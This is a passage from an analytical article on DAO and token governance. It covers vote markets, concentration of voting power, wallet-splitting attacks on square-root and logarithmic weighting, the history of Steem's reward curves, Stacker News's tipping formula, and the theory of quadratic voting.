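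The members in this model don't know which side is larger. Casella and Turban drop that assumption in *Democracy Undone. Systematic Minority Advantage in Competitive Vote Markets* (2014) and get a more extreme result. In a large electorate, the minority wins half of the time, however small it is. Most members of the majority want to sell their votes, so the majority's keenest supporter has to buy votes from his own allies to gain control, on the same terms as his opponent. If 10 percent of voters are in the minority and both sides care equally on average, majority rule satisfies 90 percent of voters, while the market satisfies 50 percent on average.

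Buyers can also come from outside the electorate. Dekel, Jackson and Wolinsky (2008) model two parties that take turns raising their offers for votes in *Vote Buying*. Each party pays for the votes it receives even if it loses. In a large election, a single vote almost never changes the result, so voters sell to the highest bidder even when they prefer the other party. The party that values victory more then wins at almost no cost, because its rival expects to be outbid and doesn't want to pay for useless votes. If the parties have limited budgets and are willing to spend them in full, the one with the larger budget wins, also at almost no cost.

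A low price for votes is therefore no evidence that little is at stake. Dekel and colleagues point out that voting shares in companies generally cost about the same as non-voting shares. They also compare vote buying with campaign promises, where voters keep control of their votes and the winner pays afterwards. With promises, voters' preferences affect the outcome, and voters near the middle can receive substantial sums. The model assumes that each party knows almost exactly what victory is worth to the other. It does not imply that vote buying always makes people worse off, because the outcome can be efficient if the parties' valuations reflect those of their supporters.

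These models leave out the buyer's risk that the tokens may lose value after a bad decision. But a small holder who sells tokens is in much the same position as the voter in a large election. The sale won't noticeably change the balance of votes, so the holder has no reason to ask how the buyer plans to use the tokens. All of these models also assume open trade, whereas a secret bribe lets a buyer control votes without other members noticing.

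### What researchers have measured in DAOs

Studies of real DAOs measure how concentrated power is among token holders, delegates or the people who vote. Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, studied holders in 48 DAOs with large treasuries. Madhwal and colleagues studied delegates, and Tchuente studied votes cast. Their percentages are not directly comparable because they have different denominators.

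| Source | Sample | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pahari and colleagues | 48 DAOs, September 2025 | DAOs where the ten largest holders have over half of the voting power | 39 |
| Pahari and colleagues | 36 DAOs that require registration to vote | Outstanding tokens registered | 21% on average |
| Madhwal and colleagues | 52 DAOs, October 2026 | Delegated votes controlled by the five largest delegates | 88.7% (median) |
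| Madhwal and colleagues | 50 DAOs, up to 20 recent proposals each | Votes cast as a share of all tokens | 4.3% (median), 9.4% (mean) |
| Tchuente | 135 DAOs, 2020–2022 | Votes cast in a quarter by the three largest voters | 88.9% (median) |

Madhwal and colleagues also counted how many of the largest delegates it takes to reach half of the delegated votes, a number they call the governance Nakamoto coefficient. The median is two. The largest delegate's median share is about 42 percent, close to A's holding in the example of four, but it ranges from less than 5 percent in one DAO to all of the delegated votes in another. Only 25 of the 54 DAOs in the sample had completed a vote in the previous year, and votes seem to be concentrated even in these active DAOs. In 14 of the 23 active DAOs with usable data, the largest delegate could meet the quorum alone.

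Growth doesn't seem to spread voting power more evenly either. DAOs whose tokens had a higher total market value had more delegates and token holders, but Madhwal and colleagues found no reliable sign that their votes were less concentrated. Newcomers with small holdings add to the number of voters but do little to change who can win.

Balietti and colleagues cite research that puts average turnout at 6.3 percent in DAOs, compared with 70 to 80 percent in traditional corporations. Some of the gap has causes other than apathy. A DAO's treasury may hold many of its tokens, and others belong to employees who cannot use them yet. Pahari and colleagues found that centralised exchanges, which hold tokens for their customers, had more than 10 percent of outstanding tokens on average. Those customers usually cannot vote. In 14 of the 36 DAOs that require registration, exchanges and lending programs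 held more tokens than were registered to vote.

Rules meant to protect a DAO can also concentrate power. Curve, Angle and Balancer give more votes, and a larger share of profits, to people who lock their tokens for longer. Many holders want the profits without the wait, so they hand their tokens to an intermediary that locks them, keeps the votes and gives the holders a tradable substitute. Pahari and colleagues found that Convex had 53 percent of the votes in Curve, StakeDAO had 57 percent in Angle, and Aura had 65 percent in Balancer. In a simple majority vote, each of these intermediaries would have a Banzhaf index of 100 percent.

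### What a list of wallets cannot show

All of these studies rely mainly on wallets, and one person can own several. Suppose A, with 40 percent of the votes, secretly owns B's wallet too. An index calculated from the list of wallets would give A's wallet 50 percent of the power and B's 16.7 percent, but A actually has 60 percent of the votes and all of the power.

Manzano Kharman and Smyth (2024), in *Perils of current DAO governance*, describe signs of hidden ownership in Dash, a cryptocurrency whose voters run special computers backed by a deposit. Researchers who examined 4,987 of these computers found several with almost identical network details, and small clusters that always voted the same way. Identical votes are weaker evidence of shared ownership, since people who agree also vote alike. But voters who reliably act together have the power of a single large holder, whether or not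 they have the same owner. A careful analyst would therefore calculate the index twice, with wallets counted separately and with suspected allies merged, and treat the results as a range.

Wallet lists can also make power look more concentrated than it is. An exchange's wallet may hold tokens that belong to thousands of customers, and the exchange may never vote with those tokens.

Concentration also does not by itself prove plutocratic capture. Madhwal and colleagues tested whether tokens with more concentrated voting had earned lower returns and found no detectable relationship among 43 DAOs. This is some evidence that large holders do not routinely loot the groups they control. But a moderate effect could easily go undetected in a sample of 43, and token prices would not reflect harm to users who own no tokens. Finding capture requires examining individual proposals to see who gained,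 who lost and how those who lost had voted.

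## Choosing the rule that turns money into votes

When a few wallets hold most of the votes, the obvious remedy is a rule that gives large balances fewer votes per coin. The usual proposal is the square root, where w coins get √w votes, so v votes cost v² coins. There is a good case for this price when everyone has exactly one account (see the section on quadratic voting), but on a blockchain people can have as many accounts as they like.

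### Five rules for the same 100 members

In the community where 99 members hold 10 coins each and one holds 1,000, a square-root rule gives the large holder 31.6 votes and the others 313 combined. But if the large holder splits the coins into 100 wallets of 10 coins each, those wallets have 316 votes in total, enough to outvote the other members.

| Votes for a wallet with w coins | Large holder, one wallet | The other 99 members | Large holder, 100 wallets |
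|---|---|---|---|
| w (linear) | 1,000 | 990 | 1,000 |
| √w | 31.6 | 313 | 316 |
| log<sub>10</sub> w | 3 | 99 | 100 |
| w, but never more than 10 | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |
| w² | 1,000,000 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The 100 wallets win under any rule that depends only on balances. Each is indistinguishable from an ordinary member's wallet, so the rule has to give it the same number of votes, and if that number is positive, 100 wallets have more votes than 99. A flat fee per wallet doesn't help if the ordinary members have to pay it too.

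The large holder can often get more votes than by copying the others. Under the square root, splitting 1,000 coins among 1,000 wallets gives 1,000 votes, and the total could grow without limit if wallets were free and coins could be divided endlessly. Under the logarithm, a wallet with one coin has no votes, so the best plan is to put about three coins in each of 333 wallets, which gives 159 votes.

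Squaring is the only rule in the table under which splitting reduces a holder's votes, in the large holder's case from 1,000,000 to 10,000. But a large holder who doesn't split has 101 times as many votes as everyone else combined. The other 99 could raise their total from 9,900 to 980,100 by pooling their coins in a single wallet, but they would still lose, and they would have to trust whoever controlled the wallet.

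### Why every curve has one fault or the other

Let f(w) be the number of votes for a wallet with w coins. A rule flattens wealth if the votes per coin, f(w)/w, fall as the balance grows. Suppose someone has x + y coins in one wallet and moves them into two wallets, with x coins in one and y in the other. Both new wallets are smaller than the old one, so every coin now brings more votes than the f(x + y)/(x + y) it brought before. Therefore

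f(x) + f(y) > x · f(x + y)/(x + y) + y · f(x + y)/(x + y) = f(x + y).

Under such a rule, every split gains votes.

Suppose instead that every split loses votes, so that f(x) + f(y) < f(x + y). Setting y equal to x gives f(2x) > 2f(x), so someone with twice as many coins has more than twice as many votes. Two people also always gain votes by pooling their coins.

If splitting or pooling coins never changes the total number of votes, then f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) for all amounts x and y. Then f(2) = 2f(1), f(½) = ½f(1), and so on for every fraction. As long as more coins never mean fewer votes, the same proportion must hold for the amounts between fractions, so f(w) = kw for some constant k, which is one vote per coin apart from the choice of unit.

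Every rule has at least one of the two faults, and some have both. For example, under a square-root rule with a minimum balance of 5 coins, people lose their votes if they split their coins into wallets of 4, but gain votes if they split 1,000 coins into wallets of 5.

*An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards* (Xi Chen, Christos Papadimitriou and Tim Roughgarden, 2019) proves a parallel result about Bitcoin, whose miners use their computers to compete for the reward for adding the next block of transactions. Dividing the reward in proportion to computing power is the only rule that treats all miners alike, always pays the reward out in full, and ensures that no miner gains by posing as several and no group gains by posing as one. This result is broader than the proof above in one respect, because it allows a miner's share to depend on what the others contribute. It assumes that miners care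 only about their average reward and not about risk.

### What splitting costs on a real blockchain

Some supporters of the square root accept all this but expect transaction fees to make splitting too expensive. Bennett and colleagues tested that defence with a model of an attacker who has a tokens and wants as many votes as possible. All costs in the model are measured in tokens:

- p is a one-time cost, such as setting up a program that distributes the tokens.
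- s is the fee for sending tokens to one more wallet.
- v is the fee for voting from one wallet, including delegation.
- m is the smallest balance that entitles a wallet to vote.

The attacker chooses a number of wallets, n, and their balances, w<sub>1</sub> to w<sub>n</sub>, each at least m, to maximise f(w<sub>1</sub>) + … + f(w<sub>n</sub>) within the budget

w<sub>1</sub> + … + w<sub>n</sub> + n(s + v) + p ≤ a.

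The main proof starts with any permitted balance b that gives a wallet some votes. Each such wallet costs b + s + v tokens in total, so the attacker can afford about (a − p)/(b + s + v) of them, each with f(b) votes. An attacker with twice the money can afford about twice as many wallets and gets about twice the votes. Voting power therefore grows at least in proportion to wealth, whatever the shape of the curve, unless the rule gives no wallet any votes. Higher fees reduce the votes per token but don't change the proportionality.

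For the square root, Bennett and colleagues also worked out the best attack. The attacker should put the same amount in every wallet, because moving a token from a fuller wallet to an emptier one gains more votes than it loses. (Mathematicians call the general version Jensen's inequality.) If c = s + v is the total fee per wallet and each wallet holds w tokens, every wallet uses up w + c tokens of the budget and has √w votes. The total is

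(a − p) × √w/(w + c).

The fraction is largest when w = c, where it equals 1/(2√c). The attacker's maximum number of votes, V, is therefore

V = (a − p)/(2√c).

The formula allows a fractional number of wallets, which matters little if the attacker has a large budget. Each wallet holds as much as it costs to set up and use, so the attacker spends half the budget on fees and still owns the other half as tokens after the vote. In the community of 100, if each wallet cost one coin in fees and p were zero, the large holder could open 500 wallets with one coin in each and cast 500 votes against the others' 313. Doubling the fee would cut the 500 votes to 354, which would still outnumber the others' votes.

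Bennett and colleagues then applied the model to 50 real proposals, the ten most recently completed as of April 2026 in each of five DAOs. The five were Uniswap, ENS (which runs a naming system for Ethereum wallets), the lending protocol Compound, and Arbitrum and ZKsync, two networks that process transactions more cheaply than Ethereum. For each proposal, they recalculated every vote under four weighting rules and calculated how much an attacker would have to spend to match all the votes cast on both sides. They used token prices and network fees from the time of each proposal and set p to zero. The table gives the average cost.

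| DAO | Linear | Square root | Logarithm | Fourth root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENS | $9.7 million | $6,600 | $3,300 | $149 |
| Compound | $11.6 million | $6,400 | $2,400 | $97 |
| ZKsync | $40.7 million | $34,700 | $1,700 | $1,800 |
| Arbitrum | $72.2 million | $24,000 | $4,300 | $970 |
| Uniswap | $302.6 million | $74,900 | $4,900 | $1,300 |

Attacks generally cost less when the voting rule discounts large balances more steeply. At Uniswap, an attack would cost about 4,000 times less under a square-root rule than under one vote per token. Based on the formula and average figures, the attacker would spend $74,900 on roughly 134,000 wallets, each holding about 28 cents' worth of UNI and costing about 28 cents in fees. An honest holder who put the same amount in a single wallet would have only 1/259 of the votes needed.

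These figures assume that everyone else votes as they did in the past. Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that a visible attack might bring out more voters and so cost more. Under the square-root rule, the attacker's cost rises in proportion to the votes on the other side. If the defenders cast 20 times as many votes, the cost at Uniswap would rise to about $1.5 million. The defenders could also split their own tokens, if they did so before the snapshot. If both sides split as much as they could, the side with more money would win again, and the fees would be wasted.

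The comparison also understates the cost of an attack under the square root because many of the recorded votes came from delegates, and the model takes the square root of a delegate's whole total. A delegate representing 1,000 people with 1,000 tokens each would have 1,000 votes, but the same people voting for themselves would have about 31,600. If every delegate at Uniswap were in that position and their supporters all voted for themselves, the attack would cost about $2.4 million. The attack's 134,000 wallets would also compete for space on the blockchain, which could raise the attacker's fees. But $2.4 million is less than 1 percent of the cost under linear voting, so even with these corrections, an attack would be far cheaper under the square root.

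Other barriers have similar limits. A refundable deposit for each wallet ties up the attacker's money without taking it. A snapshot that requires tokens to have been in a wallet for months only forces the attacker to plan ahead. A fee that rose steeply with the number of wallets a person owns would work, but the software would have to identify which wallets belong to the same person, and a group with that information wouldn't need the fee.

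Bennett and colleagues suggest requiring a proposal to pass two votes, one weighted by the square root and the other linear. An attacker with $74,900 would win the square-root vote at Uniswap but lose the linear one. Requiring both votes blocks the cheap attack that square-root weighting made possible, but it doesn't protect against a majority holder. In the community of 100, the large holder could win both votes by using 100 wallets. The square-root vote adds protection only if the group can also verify that its voters are different people.

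### Steem's squared rewards

Steem, a social media blockchain launched in 2016, tried the opposite kind of curve. Users of its main website, Steemit, vote on posts, and the software divides a pool of new coins among the posts according to the votes. The design paper, *Steem* (Larimer, Scott and colleagues, 2016), proposed one vote per coin, but only for coins that the holder had locked. Holders who wanted their coins back would receive them in 104 weekly instalments.

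The designers were worried about people voting for themselves. If each post's reward is proportional to its votes, every user can collect a guaranteed share of the pool by voting for their own posts, however bad. If everyone does this, the pool goes back to the coin holders in proportion to their holdings and rewards nobody for writing well. Larimer and colleagues therefore squared the votes. A post with V votes receives the share

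V² / (the sum of the squared votes of all posts).

Steem squared the total vote for each post rather than the balance of each wallet, so splitting coins among several wallets made no difference if they all voted for the same post. Spreading the votes over several posts reduced the total reward. Squaring kept the posts in the same order and changed only how much each one earned.

If the community of 100 shared out a pool in this way, small holders would have little reason to vote for themselves. Suppose the large holder votes for one post, 98 small holders vote for another, and the remaining small holder votes for her own. She would get 0.5 percent of the pool under proportional rewards but only 0.005 percent under squared rewards. The large holder would have more reason to vote for himself. If he votes for his own post and the 99 small holders spread their votes evenly over nine others, he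 gets 50 percent of the pool under proportional rewards and 90 percent under squared rewards.

Larimer and colleagues admitted that large holders would have an "even greater incentive to defect by voting for themselves". They relied on other users to vote down those holders' posts, and on the holders' interest in the coin's price. They also argued that the wealthiest person rarely has much more than the next couple of people combined. None of this would reassure the community of 100, where the large holder has 50 times as much as the next two combined. Interest in the coin's price is also a weak deterrent, as it is for large holders who vote themselves payments from a DAO's treasury.

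Steem's squared rule lasted less than a year after the first payouts. Vandeberg, a senior developer at Steemit, the company that ran the site, recounts the history in *Reward Curve Deep Dive*. Steem launched with an even steeper rule, the cube of the votes, and changed it to the square before the first payouts on 4 July 2016. On 20 June 2017 it switched to proportional rewards. Vandeberg had announced the plan in *Proposing Steem Equality 0.19.0 as the Next Fork*, promising everyone a say "directly proportional to their stake". He later wrote that the squared rule had made the rich richer at a rate that felt extremely unfair, and reported, without giving figures, that income inequality on Steem had fallen since the change.

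Some users had warned that proportional rewards would bring back the original problem. One such warning, *Why I Advise Against Linear Reward*, argues that selfish users can automate votes for their own posts and steadily gain on those who vote for other people. Voting the posts down doesn't solve this, because the confiscated rewards return to the pool, where selfish users can claim a share of them. The 2017 plan may have made this worse by also letting users put four to ten times as much of their voting power into a single vote. A commenter objected that users would then need to write far fewer posts to spend all of their voting power on themselves.

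By 2019 Steemit had accepted much of this criticism. Its *Improving the Economics of Steem* lists self-voting and spam among the problems to solve. It also lists users who, instead of looking for good posts, lent their voting power to "bidbots", automated accounts that sold votes. Vandeberg added that proportional rewards had made it easier for cheats to divide their coins among many accounts and hide what they were doing.

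*A Puff of Steem* (Kiayias, Livshits and colleagues, 2019) supports the view that linear weighting stops fake accounts without making voters honest. It models Steemit as a group of users with limited attention who vote on a list of posts, with each vote weighted by the user's coins, and compares the resulting order with an ideal one that gives everyone's opinion equal weight. Selfish voters could push chosen posts far up the list and seriously reduce its quality. Even when all users voted honestly, the system could fail to put the best post first if the list had more than 70 posts.

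Steemit's next idea was a curve that starts out like the square and gradually straightens. A post with n votes counts as n²/(n + 1), which is close to n² when n is tiny and close to n when n is large. Vandeberg's worked example uses n²/(n/5 + 1), which straightens more slowly, so 5 votes count as 12.5, 10 as 33.3 and 20 as 80. Doubling the votes from 5 to 10 multiplies the reward by 2.67, and doubling them again multiplies it by 2.4. For very large n, the curve approaches a line with a slope of 5 (Vandeberg's post mistakenly gives 10).

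On this curve, splitting votes among several posts always reduces the total reward, but the loss is small for anyone with enough coins to put many on each post. With the slower version, a holder of 1,000 coins who votes for 100 of his own posts with 10 coins each loses 33 percent of the reward he would get by voting for only one. If he votes for ten posts with 100 coins each, he loses only 4 percent. The curve also penalizes ordinary users who aren't trying to cheat. A post that attracts only 5 votes gets half the reward per vote that a very popular post gets.

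Steem changed its reward curve on 27 August 2019. In *Hardfork 21 is HAPPENING. What will change?*, the Steemit Team (2019) expected posts that would have earned more than 20 STEEM to earn more under the new rules, and all others to earn less. The same update raised the voters' share of each reward from 25 to 50 percent and gave users a separate allowance of downvotes, so that downvoting abuse no longer reduced what they could earn from upvotes. One commenter replied that most posts got nowhere near 20 STEEM without bought votes, so the new curve made the bidbots more necessary. This side effect is plausible under any rule that pays more per vote to popular posts, because the first votes a writer buys raise the value of all the later ones.

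### Stacker News's logarithm

Stacker News, the bitcoin forum where tips affect ranking, went in the opposite direction from Steem and flattened large payments. Under the formula it published in March 2025, a user who tips a post adds

trust × log<sub>10</sub>(total amount tipped)

to its ranking score. For a user with a trust score of 1, a tip of 10 satoshis is worth one vote, 100 satoshis two votes and 1,000 satoshis three. The formula uses the total that each user has tipped a post, so tipping the same post repeatedly from one account brings no advantage.

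Splitting a payment among several accounts would buy more votes if the accounts were trusted. With a trust score of 1 for each account, 1,000 satoshis are worth 3 votes from one account and 100 votes from 100 accounts that tip 10 satoshis each. Stacker News presents the 30 percent it withholds from tips as its protection against this. The fee makes self-promotion more expensive, but it doesn't make splitting less attractive, because the total fee is the same however the money is divided. Someone who tips his own post 1,000 satoshis loses 300 to the fee whether he uses one account or 100, but that is 100 satoshis per vote with one account and only 3 per vote with 100 accounts.

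A flat charge on every tip would discourage splitting. At 10 satoshis per tip, the single account would pay 10 and the 100 accounts would pay 1,000 in total. But the charge would double the cost of an honest reader's 10-satoshi tip, and Bennett and colleagues' proof implies that it could only slow down a rich attacker.

The formula's real protection is the trust score. New accounts start with zero trust, so a hundred of them add nothing to a post's ranking, whatever they pay. The proof by Bennett and colleagues doesn't apply because it assumes that some balance is enough to give a new wallet a vote, and no amount of money gives a new Stacker News account one. According to SimpleStacker's *The Math Behind SN's Web of Trust*, users earn trust by tipping posts that others later tip, with some allowance for the relative size of the tips. An attacker could prepare 100 accounts by tipping promising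 posts for months, and once other users trusted them, splitting a payment among them would again increase its influence. The protection therefore depends on how much time and effort it takes to build a trusted account.

Stacker News has announced a plan to remove trust from its ranking. Anyone who wants to copy the site's rule can check its public code to see which version is running. If the site removed trust but kept the logarithm, a user could turn 3 votes into 100 by splitting a 1,000-satoshi tip among 100 accounts. To prevent that without trust scores, the site would have to count tips in proportion to their size, which would give an advertiser who spent 1,000 satoshis as much influence as 100 readers who tipped 10 each.

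## Quadratic voting: why the price is the square of the votes

Splitting works only for someone with several accounts. If a group can hold each member to one account, then under certain assumptions, charging the square of the number of votes is the only pricing rule that leads people to buy votes in proportion to how much the outcome matters to them. The side with more at stake in total therefore wins.

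Quadratic voting works only if voters spend the money. Giving each wallet the square root of its token balance is not quadratic voting in this sense, because holders keep their tokens.

### How many votes a person buys

Under quadratic voting, one vote costs $1, two cost $4 and three cost $9. The first vote therefore adds $1 to the bill, the second adds $3 and the third adds $5. A sensible voter stops when the next vote would cost more than it is worth to her.

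Let B be the most she would pay to have her side win, and let p be the chance that one more vote changes the result. One more vote is then worth pB to her. The cost of v votes is v², which rises at a rate of 2v, so she buys votes until pB = 2v. This gives

v = pB/2.

If everyone has the same p, someone with three times the stake buys three times as many votes. Adding up all the votes, with opponents' votes and stakes counted as negative, gives

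total votes = (p/2) × total stakes.

Since p is positive, the proposal passes exactly when its supporters have more at stake than its opponents.

Suppose a proposal would cost 60 members of a group 1 unit each and bring the other 40 members 3 units each. The supporters would gain 120 units in total and the opponents would lose 60, but the proposal would fail under majority rule by 60 votes to 40. If a unit is $2,000 and everyone puts p at one in 1,000, another vote is worth $2 to each opponent, who buys one vote for $1, and $6 to each supporter, who buys three votes for $9. The proposal then passes by 120 votes to 60.

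### Why other prices fail

If v votes cost v<sup>a</sup> instead of v², then by the same reasoning each person's votes are proportional to B<sup>1/(a − 1)</sup>, which equals B only when a = 2.

A cubic price gives too little weight to strong preferences, because someone with four times as much to gain or lose buys only twice the votes. If ten people would each gain 4 and 30 people would each lose 1, the proposal would fail by 20 votes to 30 despite doing more good than harm. A price of v<sup>1.5</sup> gives strong preferences too much weight, because someone with three times as much to gain or lose buys nine times the votes. If ten people would each gain 3 and 60 people would each lose 1, the proposal would pass by 90 votes to 60 even though it would do more harm than good.

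*Quadratic Voting* (Lalley and Weyl, 2018) shows that, among smooth prices that are the same for both sides and rise more and more steeply, only v², or a fixed multiple of it, picks the better option for every number of voters, every set of stakes and every value of p on which the voters agree. The proof, in *An Online Appendix to "Quadratic Voting"* (Lalley and Weyl, 2017), generalises the two examples. If a price makes people buy votes out of proportion to their stakes, there are always two opposing groups where the one with less at stake wins.

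As the exponent a approaches 1, the person with the largest stake in the outcome buys vastly more votes than anyone else and becomes a dictator, much as in the vote markets that Casella and colleagues studied. As a grows without limit, everyone buys exactly one vote, which is majority rule. Lalley and Weyl describe the quadratic price as the best point between these extremes.

### From Vickrey's auction to a price for votes

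Another, older explanation for the square is that it represents the average harm a voter does to other people by pushing for one side. Tideman and Plassmann's *Efficient Collective Decision-Making, Marginal Cost Pricing, and Quadratic Voting* (2016) traces this idea to an auction that William Vickrey described in 1961. Bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, which is what the item was worth to the person who would otherwise have had it. The winner therefore pays for the loss that winning causes, and bidders do best by bidding what the item is worth to them.

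Edward Clarke applied the principle to public decisions in 1971, and Theodore Groves described the whole family of such methods. In Clarke's version, people state how much they would pay for their side to win, and the side with the larger total wins. Anyone whose statement changes the result pays the margin by which the other side would have won without it. If Ann would pay $30 for a proposal, and Bob and Carol would pay $10 and $15 to stop it, the proposal passes and Ann pays $25. Under this rule, each person does best by stating the true amount, whatever the others state.

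However, two people can defeat Clarke's method by working together. If Ann and a friend each claim that the proposal is worth $1,000 to them, either claim is enough to pass it. Removing one would not change the result, so neither of them pays anything, however little they really care.

In 1979 Kenneth Arrow, and separately Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet, proposed charging people for the harm they could expect to cause, whether or not they changed the result. In a large group, each extra dollar that a person claims has about the same small chance, p, of tipping the decision. The tenth dollar matters only if everyone else leans the other way by about $10, in which case tipping the decision costs them about $10. The hundredth dollar costs them about $100 if it matters. The expected harm from claiming X dollars is therefore about

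p × (1 + 2 + … + X) ≈ pX²/2,

which is proportional to the square of the claim.

The organiser would have to know p to charge exactly this amount. Jacob Goeree and Jingjing Zhang proposed such a price, which depends on the number of voters and on how widely their stakes vary. Quadratic voting leaves p out of the price. Voters then all understate their stakes by the same factor, so the side with the larger total stake still wins.

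Groves and John Ledyard had already suggested a quadratic price in 1977, for choosing how much of a public good to provide. Soon afterwards, Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser designed a version without money. Each citizen divided a fixed number of points among several public goods, and their influence on the amount of each good was the square root of the points they assigned to it. Weyl proposed the quadratic price for yes-or-no decisions in 2012.

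### What happens in a large group

The derivation takes p as given. But if the members in the example foresaw a result of 120 to 60, they would see that one more vote could not matter, and they would buy fewer. The number of votes people buy depends on p, and p depends on the number of votes people buy. Lalley and Weyl (2014), in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, looked for the equilibria of this process, in which nobody could do better by buying a different number of votes. They made these assumptions:

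- There are two options, and everybody votes, with one account each and without coordinating.
- Each person's stake is an independent random draw from the same distribution. Everyone knows the distribution, which has a largest possible stake on each side, but people know only their own stake.
- People care only about their own stake in the outcome and the money they pay. They are neutral towards risk.
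- Close to a tie, the outcome shifts gradually from one option to the other, as it might if a recount could reverse a narrow result.

According to the theorem, the expected loss from choosing the wrong option, relative to what is at stake, approaches zero as the group grows. This holds in every equilibrium where people with the same stake buy the same number of votes.

When one side has more at stake on average, its equilibrium lead is just large enough to make overturning it barely worthwhile, even for the most extreme opponent possible. If it were certain that nobody would try to overturn the expected result, that side would have no reason to buy votes, and a single opponent could then win for almost nothing. For example, if the largest possible stake is $10,000, the lead is about 100 votes, because 100 votes cost $10,000. The lead stays near 100 however many people vote, so in a group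 of a million, the average member adds only a ten-thousandth of a vote to it.

Almost everyone buys votes in proportion to their stake. Very rarely, the group includes an opponent whose stake is so close to the maximum that he buys about 100 votes and overturns the result alone. This possibility gives everyone else a reason to vote. The chance of having such an opponent is roughly proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of voters, so mistakes are about ten times rarer in a group ten times larger.

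If the two sides have equal stakes on average, there is no such extremist. Everyone buys votes roughly in proportion to their stake, and the number each person buys falls slowly as the group grows, to a tenth when the group is 10,000 times larger. Lalley and Weyl prove that the loss also approaches zero as the group grows in this case, but only conjecture that it shrinks in proportion to 1/N.

The theorem describes what happens as the number of voters grows without limit, so it gives no guarantee for a group of 100. For smaller groups, Lalley and Weyl cite numerical work in which quadratic voting rarely lost more than a few percent of the possible welfare, while majority rule could lose nearly all of it.

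The assumption that stakes have an upper limit is questionable in token communities, where a few members may have vastly more at stake than the rest. Weyl (2015), in *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting*, estimates the loss without this limit, using approximations instead of full proofs. If stakes above any given size are eight times as common as stakes above twice that size, the loss falls only in proportion to 1/√N. A group 100 times larger then has a tenth of the loss instead of a hundredth.

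The assumption that each person has only one account matters even more, because the price works only if it applies to all of a person's votes together. Weyl estimates that one extreme voter posing as one or two dozen people could do significant damage in an electorate the size of California's if the other voters did not expect it.

### Paying with money

The theorem measures stakes by willingness to pay, which is higher for rich people. If a dollar matters only a tenth as much to one voter as to another, the first voter buys ten times as many votes for the same gain in welfare. Those votes cost 100 times as many dollars, but paying for them reduces the voter's welfare by only ten times as much. Kaplow and Kominers (2016) point out in *Who Will Vote Quadratically?* that a dollar matters a tenth as much to someone with ten times the wealth if welfare rises with the logarithm of wealth, so that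 each doubling of wealth adds the same amount of welfare.

Suppose an outcome is worth $20,000 to a rich member, and preventing it is worth $2,000 to each of nine poorer members who care just as much. If p is again one in 1,000, the rich member buys ten votes for $100, each of the others buys one for $1, and the rich member wins by ten to nine.

The usual design refunds the proceeds, with each person receiving an equal share of what everyone else paid. Nobody's refund depends on their own payment, so the refund doesn't change how many votes they buy, and Tideman and Plassmann show that the refunds exactly use up the money collected. In the example, each poorer member pays $1 and gets $12 back, while the rich member pays $100 and gets $1 back. The poorer members each gain $11, far too little to compensate them for losing an outcome worth $2,000 to them. Refunds stop the organiser from profiting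 from the vote and move a little money from big spenders to everyone else, but they don't change who wins.

A DAO could easily get the refund wrong. If it kept the proceeds in its treasury, a holder with half the tokens would in effect get back half of what they paid, and would buy twice as many votes as someone who cared as much about the outcome but held hardly any tokens. Refunding an equal amount to every wallet would pay people to open more wallets.

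### Paying with voice credits

If everyone receives the same number of voice credits, wealth no longer affects how many votes a person can cast. But credits are worth saving only if there is something else to spend them on. If there is only one question and each person has 100 credits, everyone who cares at all spends all 100 and casts ten votes, and the result is the same as under majority rule.

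With several questions, people have to choose. Let a voter have C credits and stakes of B<sub>1</sub> to B<sub>m</sub> in m questions, and suppose that one more vote has the same chance of mattering in each. The best plan is to cast

v<sub>k</sub> = √C × B<sub>k</sub> / √(B<sub>1</sub>² + … + B<sub>m</sub>²)

votes on question k. With 100 credits and stakes of 3 and 4, this gives six votes and eight votes, which cost 36 and 64 credits. Stakes of 30 and 40 also give six votes and eight votes. Credits show which questions a person cares about most, but not whether that person cares more than anyone else.

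This can reverse the result of the first example. Suppose the 40 supporters, who would gain 3 each from the proposal, also each have a stake of 4 in a second question, while the 60 opponents have no interest in that question. Each supporter casts six votes for the proposal and each opponent casts ten against. The proposal fails by 240 votes to 600, although its benefits are still twice its costs.

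Lalley and Weyl give two conditions under which the original argument would work with credits. There must be many questions, each so minor that a credit saved for later has a steady value. The group must also regard the distribution of credits as fair, in the sense that it is willing to measure welfare in credits. In the example, the supporters value credits more because they have another use for them, so the proposal is worth fewer credits to them. A group that measures welfare in credits would therefore consider the result of the vote correct.

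Georgescu, Fox and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* that nobody had rigorously analysed the version with equal budgets, and proposed a formal model of it. In the model, voters spread their credits over several options, one of which wins, and leftover credits are worthless. They suggest that the results for money carry over when groups are large, because people in large groups want to spend so little that any budget is enough. But people spend little money because they can use the rest for other things. Voters have no reason to save credits that will be worthless, so this argument does not show that the results carry over.

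Credits also give power to whoever sets the agenda. Kaplow and Kominers describe how someone could put a few outrageous proposals on a ballot and lead voters to spend most of their budgets defeating them, with little left for the questions that matter. Or voters might all save their credits, expecting the proposals to fail, and let a small group pass one. A community that uses credits should therefore limit who can add questions and let people carry unspent credits forward.

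### Partners who share the cost

One buyer pays V² dollars for V votes. If n partners split the purchase equally, each buys V/n votes for V²/n² dollars, and together they pay V²/n dollars. For example, 100 votes cost one person $10,000, but ten partners pay $100 each, or $1,000 in total.

Partners also want more votes than they would buy separately, because each counts the benefit to the whole group. Suppose ten of the 60 opponents in the first example agree to act together. Each extra vote is worth $2 to each of them, or $20 to the group, so each partner buys ten votes instead of one. The proposal now fails by 120 votes to 150.

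The partners have good reason to cheat one another. One who secretly bought a single vote instead of ten would save $99, and the nine missing votes would have been worth only $18 to him. The others can check how many votes he bought if the votes are on a public blockchain, but not if ballots are secret.

This temptation is much weaker when the partners are trying to overturn a settled result. Overturning a lead of 100 votes alone costs $10,000, so one person would do it only if the outcome were worth at least that much to him. Four partners can each buy 25 votes for $625, so the outcome needs to be worth only a little more than $625 to each of them. Once three have paid, the fourth has good reason to pay too, because his votes decide the result.

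Weyl estimates that three to seven of the most extreme voters could do serious damage in an electorate the size of California's if nobody expected them to cooperate. The group would need nearly 100 members to hold together despite the temptation to cheat. If other voters knew that such groups were likely, they would buy more votes in defence, and the group would need roughly 1,000 members. Weyl concludes that the authorities would probably notice a conspiracy of that size, but a DAO with a few hundred voters has a much smaller electorate and no police.

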